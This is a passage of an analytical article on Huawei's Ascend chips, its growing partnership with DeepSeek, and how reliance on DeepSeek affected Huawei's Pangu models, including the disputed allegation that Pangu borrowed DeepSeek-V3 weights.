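Running R1-Safe takes at least eight Atlas 800T A2 servers, according to the page, twice what CTyun asks for to run R1 at 16-bit precision. The extra servers may be needed because the published script runs the model in Huawei's training framework. R1-Safe was still a useful demonstration for Huawei, because companies that wanted to offer R1 to the Chinese public had to satisfy the censors, and it showed them a way to do so on Ascend.

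In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced a larger project, in which a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had completed "full-parameter post-training" of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Post-training is further training after a model has learned from its main body of text. "Full-parameter" means that the team adjusted all the model's weights, while less demanding methods adjust only a small addition to them. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weights and the records used to update them. For V4-Pro, that comes to about 25.6 terabytes, or all the memory of 200 910Cs, before the chips process any text.

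James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, credits Huawei with leading the work. Cailianshe names a project team at the Shenzhen Hetao institute first and lists Huawei among several partners. If Cailianshe is right, the result is slightly better news for Huawei, because Huawei needs outsiders to be able to train models on its chips.

### From host to partner

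In February 2025 Huawei adapted a finished DeepSeek model to run on Ascend, but when DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, Ascend support was ready the same day. Huawei attributed this to technical collaboration between the two companies and said its whole range of SuperPoDs could run the V4 models. DeepSeek did not favour Huawei exclusively, however. National Business Daily also reported in its headlines that day that chips from Cambricon, a Chinese competitor, were ready for V4.

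On 30 September, DeepSeek published a set of programming tools for Ascend. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) reports that it and Huawei had also worked together on a machine that links 128 Ascend 950 chips. Huawei had been advertising a version with 8,192 chips. DeepSeek evidently influenced the smaller design, since Cailianshe describes the machine and its network as jointly defined. Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026) reports that machines of this type were handling DeepSeek's live traffic by December.

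The tools cover matrix multiplication, communication between chips, and attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. DeepSeek had already published a counterpart to each for Nvidia's chips. The most important tool is a version of TileLang, a programming language in which engineers can write operators without dealing with every detail of the chip. 龙 reports in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限* that DeepSeek wrote most of the operators for training V4 in TileLang, and that every TileLang operator it uses in training now has a fast version for Ascend. DeepSeek says performance in several key tests came close to the hardware's limits.

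Huawei benefited here from opening CANN. *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* (Uko, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's tools build on CANN. Huawei also gave access to the chip's low-level instructions so that TileLang could use them. But TileLang doesn't tie developers to Ascend the way CUDA ties them to Nvidia. It makes it easier to move from Nvidia to Huawei, but also from Huawei to another chipmaker, and DeepSeek has said it hopes the Ascend version will serve as an example for other chips. Huawei can accept that while it is the challenger, but would welcome it less if Ascend became the standard.

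DeepSeek may also become a large Ascend customer itself. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for a new data centre, about 50 times as many as Fang reports for the first deployment.

### Too few chips

Huawei may not be able to fill DeepSeek's order quickly. Shortages of parts such as high-end memory would limit production of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands in 2026, according to the Bloomberg report as relayed in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026). Huawei also has other customers to supply and wants to export a few chips, so the order could take more than a year. Xu promised in the 2025 roadmap that the 950DT would use memory designed by Huawei, but Huawei still has to get enough of that memory made.

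The shortage affected DeepSeek's customers. When DeepSeek warned them in April that V4's throughput was limited, it also told them to expect a sharp cut in V4-Pro's price once Huawei's Ascend 950 machines arrived in the second half of the year. DeepSeek was explaining why V4 was slow, but it was also, in effect, advertising Huawei's next product. 龙's article links to a September report that Huawei, Cambricon and others had raised the prices of AI chips, some by 20% to 50% in two months.

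In early 2025, Huawei needed a reason for customers to try its chips. Now that it can't fill its orders, extra demand is less useful to it, except that it can charge more. DeepSeek's engineering is now probably more useful to Huawei than DeepSeek's fame, especially if it helps Huawei sell Ascend chips for training.

### Could DeepSeek train a model on Ascend?

Training a new model from scratch, or pre-training, is much harder than serving one. The chips have to calculate how to change every weight as well as produce an answer, and thousands of them must stay synchronized for weeks. Pre-training also takes far more computation than most post-training. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, only about 5,000 of them for post-training. The Shenzhen project therefore showed that Ascend chips can update a very large model, but it did not include pre-training. Feng (2026),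 in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, describes Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with training.

On 3 November 2026 Cailianshe reported, citing several people in the supply chain, that DeepSeek plans to pre-train its next model, V5, on Ascend. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the chip as the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) repeats the story from STAR Market Daily, Cailianshe's sister publication, so it is not independent confirmation.

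Two months earlier, Bloomberg's sources had said that DeepSeek had no plans to train on the 950DT, even though Huawei designed that chip partly for training. They also said DeepSeek had tried to train earlier models on Huawei's chips but kept relying on Nvidia's. The plan may have changed after DeepSeek finished its Ascend tools, or one set of anonymous sources may be wrong. The tools make the V5 report more believable, because DeepSeek would have had little need for Ascend versions of all its training operators just to answer users' questions. But a training run requires more than these operators, and DeepSeek has not announced one.

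## What relying on DeepSeek meant for Pangu

Huawei could sell Ascend machines whether its customers ran Pangu or DeepSeek, but that did little to help the Pangu team, which now had a free and famous rival inside its own company's products. DeepSeek may have filled gaps in Pangu's range, taken over as Huawei's general language model, become the standard the team had to meet, or done more than one of these.

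### Pangu's place in the catalogue

Besides language models, Pangu includes models for images, forecasting and scientific computing, and versions for industries such as finance, mining and medicine, according to Huawei Cloud's product manual, *盘古大模型 产品介绍* (2025). One forecasting model predicts the quality of coke so that steelmakers can choose a cheaper blend of coal. Another model predicts rainfall worldwide on a grid of about 25 kilometres. V3 and R1 work only with text, so hosting them did not threaten this part of the business.

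The manual, dated 16 September 2025, presents DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as third-party models that complement Pangu's models. For language models, that description understates the overlap. Customers could choose from 15 Pangu language models and 15 outside ones, seven from DeepSeek and eight from the Qwen family, and both lists included general-purpose and reasoning models. Huawei Cloud described R1 as a recognised industry leader, even though it was offering Pangu to the same customers.

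Pangu's one advantage was that customers could fine-tune nine of its 15 models (train them further on their own data), while they could only test and run DeepSeek's. A bank that wanted a model to learn its own way of classifying loans therefore had a reason to pick Pangu. Huawei could train R1 further on Ascend, as it did to make R1-Safe, so the restriction was its choice. It may have wanted to protect Pangu, but cost explains the restriction equally well, because few customers would pay for as many chips as R1-Safe took.

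Pangu was not obviously cheaper to run, either. According to Huawei Cloud's figures, R1 handled 256 requests at once on 16 "inference units" of rented capacity, or 16 per unit. Pangu's heaviest reasoning model with the same limit on text length handled 104 on eight units, or 13 per unit. The comparison is rough because it leaves out how fast each model answers.

### DeepSeek in Huawei's own products

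On 5 February 2025, four days after the cloud launch, Huawei connected DeepSeek to Xiaoyi, its phone assistant, according to the Chinese site ganhuoku.cn. This is better evidence than the cloud service that DeepSeek was displacing Pangu, because Huawei itself chooses which models its assistant uses. However, DeepSeek's R1 appeared in Xiaoyi as a beta in a gallery of agents, so Huawei had not necessarily replaced the model that answered everyday requests.

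Pangu was also struggling before DeepSeek became famous. It had a head start over most Chinese competitors, but DIGITIMES's *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* reports that Pangu gradually lost visibility after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, as Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance released their own models. It kept some of the government, corporate and industrial market but had little influence among developers.

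Alibaba's experience suggests that hosting DeepSeek doesn't have to ruin a company's own model. Alibaba began offering DeepSeek in the same week as Huawei, and by September Huawei was offering eight of Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek didn't cause Pangu's weakness, but it probably made that weakness harder to ignore.

DeepSeek may since have also taken over the job of advising Huawei's chip designers, which would naturally fall to an in-house model team. Chip designers have to decide years ahead which calculations to make fast, so they need advice from people who build leading models. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek was working closely with Huawei on the design of future chips. Pangu's engineers presumably advise the designers too. But Shan and Patel's remark that Huawei lacks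 a frontier laboratory came that same month, well after Huawei had relaunched Pangu, so the new version had evidently not changed their minds.

### A model with DeepSeek's proportions

In April and May 2025, Huawei published papers on two large language models and compared both with R1. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a 135-billion-parameter model that Huawei trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. Huawei called the model's results competitive with R1's. But the model is "dense", so every token passes through all its parameters. It therefore uses 3.6 times as many parameters per token as R1, and each answer takes much more arithmetic.

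The Pangu team switched to a mixture of experts for its second model. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a model that has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion of them for each token. The team aimed for about 700 billion from the start, narrowed the options to some 10,000 designs, and simulated how fast each would train and run on 910B chips. One of the eight fastest had the same main dimensions as DeepSeek-V3. The chosen design had the same number of layers and experts as V3 but represented each token with 7,680 numbers instead of 7,168.

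Longer lists add more arithmetic than memory traffic, which suits Ascend chips because they have a lot of computing power relative to the speed of their memory and network. The longer lists also account almost exactly for the difference in size. Nearly all of such a model's parameters are in matrices with one side as long as the list, so the total grows in proportion: 671 billion × 7,680 / 7,168 = 719 billion.

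The model also borrows V3's method of compressing the KV cache and its module for predicting an extra token, and the team cites DeepSeek's work for both. The team made some of its own choices in training, including how to balance the load across experts. A gating network can send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and their chips idle. V3 counters this mainly by adjusting a bias for each expert. The Pangu team instead used a penalty, calculated over groups of chips that share a set of experts. It also moved experts between chips as the load shifted, which improved the use of the chips' computing power by about 10%.

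In Huawei's own comparison, the new model beat R1 on seven of 12 general benchmarks, tied on two and lost on three. Its largest lead was on a test of factual questions in Chinese, where it scored 70.3 against 63.7, and it lost by 1.6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It also scored higher on two sets of medical questions. On these figures, Huawei had roughly caught up with the version of R1 released in January. By the end of May, though, DeepSeek had released a stronger version, R1-0528, and Huawei Cloud added it to the Pangu service in June.

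### What training shows that hosting cannot

Customers who wanted to train their own models on Ascend needed evidence that this would work. DeepSeek could not provide it, because it had trained V3 on Nvidia chips. The Pangu team could, by using several thousand Ascend chips to match a model that anyone could download free, even if few people ever used the result.

The team measured what share of the chips' theoretical computing power went into the model's own calculations. Its first setup, on about 4,000 chips, reached 18.9%. The final one, on about 6,000, reached 30% and processed 1.46 million tokens per second. The largest single gain came from reducing the time the Ascend chips spent waiting for ordinary processors to assign them work.

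DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At 1.46 million tokens per second, that much training would take roughly 117 days without interruptions and use about 17 million chip-hours, six times the 2.788 million GPU-hours that V3 took. Pangu's model is slightly larger, but most of the gap comes from slower chips. Huawei could therefore plausibly train a model of this class on Ascend if it could spare thousands of chips for months.

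### The allegation about V3's weights

Two months later, an anonymous writer cast doubt on how Huawei had made the 718-billion-parameter model. It began as a dispute about a smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE, and about Alibaba rather than DeepSeek. On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which suggested that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen 2.5 14B. (DIGITIMES places the dispute in 2024, which is a mistake.)

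HonestAGI's method compares how parameter values are distributed in models' attention layers. Models with a known common origin kept very similar patterns even after extensive further training, while most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Zhang (2025) reports a correlation of 0.927 between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen. That is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that one model came from the other. The critics also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code, which is even weaker evidence, because a developer can reuse a rival's code and train new weights with it.

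Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research division, denied the charge on 5 July. It said Pangu Pro MoE was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab acknowledged using some open-source code but said it had followed the licences and labelled the code clearly, according to Tech Edition (2025).

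The next day, an essay titled *盘古之殇* (roughly, "The Sorrow of Pangu") brought DeepSeek into the dispute. Its author, who claimed to work on Pangu at Noah's Ark Lab, posted it in a GitHub repository named True-Story-of-Pangu. According to the essay, V3 and R1 shocked the team and increased doubts within Huawei about its work, so the team started on a 718-billion-parameter model in imitation of the size of DeepSeek's. One group allegedly loaded V3's weights, froze them, and continued training. Another trained a model of the same size from scratch and ran into one problem after another.

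This allegation is unproven. The author is anonymous, relied partly on what colleagues had said, and provided no internal records, citing fear of being identified. The claim about size is believable because the dimensions in Huawei's own paper support it. Those dimensions don't settle the claim about weights, because a team could either build a model to V3's published design without using V3's parameters or enlarge V3's matrices and keep the original values inside them.

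Huawei's denial does not settle the matter either, since it came a day before the essay and covered only Pangu Pro MoE.

Starting from V3 would have undermined Huawei's claim that the 718-billion-parameter model showed Ascend could handle every stage of training. If the model inherited V3's weights, much of its training was done on Nvidia chips, and its good benchmark scores would be weak evidence of Ascend's training ability. Building on a DeepSeek model would not have been scandalous in itself, as Huawei openly built R1-Safe on R1.

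The author did not dispute that Ascend could train large models, and wrote in a later update that the team had trained both the 135-billion-parameter model and a 718-billion-parameter one from scratch on a large Ascend cluster. It is unclear from the essay which of the two models Huawei described in its May paper.

On 15 October 2025 Huawei released the weights of an updated version of Pangu Ultra MoE, which it again described as trained on Ascend (*openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!*, 2025). DeepSeek-V3's weights are public too, so researchers can now compare the two models matrix by matrix, which would be more conclusive than arguing about an anonymous essay. Customers need as much hardware to run the updated model as to run R1 at 16-bit precision, at least 32 Ascend chips with 64 GB each.

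### The rebuilding under Richard Yu

Huawei reorganised the Pangu team and put it under Richard Yu, the head of its consumer business, who took over in autumn 2025. At Huawei's developer conference in June 2026, Yu admitted that Pangu had not performed well enough, which he considered unacceptable given its early start. He said he wanted to make it the world's leading large model.

DIGITIMES reports that Yu has put Pangu at the core of Huawei's AI strategy, which is hard to reconcile with Eric Xu's statement in September 2025 that Huawei is not a large model company. The difference may partly reflect their responsibilities, since Xu was talking about Huawei's infrastructure business and Yu sells phones. Huawei announced a Pangu model with 30 billion parameters that would run on its phones' Kirin chips. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, the smaller of its two V4 models, has 284 billion parameters, far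 too many for a phone.

The main result so far is openPangu 2.0 Pro, which Huawei unveiled at the same conference. It has 505 billion parameters, and Huawei says it pre-trained the model entirely on 910B chips, without Nvidia GPUs. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* suggests that, if confirmed, this would be the first open-weight model above 500 billion parameters trained that way. That overlooks the larger model Huawei released the previous October, unless the essay's allegation is true and applies to that model. Huawei has also promised to open up its pre-training code and post-training process, which would let outsiders examine more than the finished weights.

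The success of Huawei's chip business may also be holding Pangu back. According to AI-RADAR's *Huawei Launches openPangu 2.0*, Yu linked the new model's size to the need to devote much of Huawei's computing power to other Chinese companies. This makes more sense as a reason the model isn't larger, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro is about three times its size, though the article treats it as a reason the model is so large. AI-RADAR is a weak source for this. But the conflict is real, because a chip that Huawei sells or rents to someone running DeepSeek is not available to train Pangu, and Huawei has been short of chips all year.

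It is hard to tell how far Pangu has caught up with DeepSeek. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scored DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 52 on its Intelligence Index in April, ten points above V3.2 and second among open-weight reasoning models. DeepSeek has since replaced that version with V4 Pro 0813, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 (Non-reasoning)の知能、性能、料金の分析*. Huawei's openPangu 2.0 Pro appears to have no independent score on the same index, so customers choosing between it and V4 Pro would have to run their own tests.
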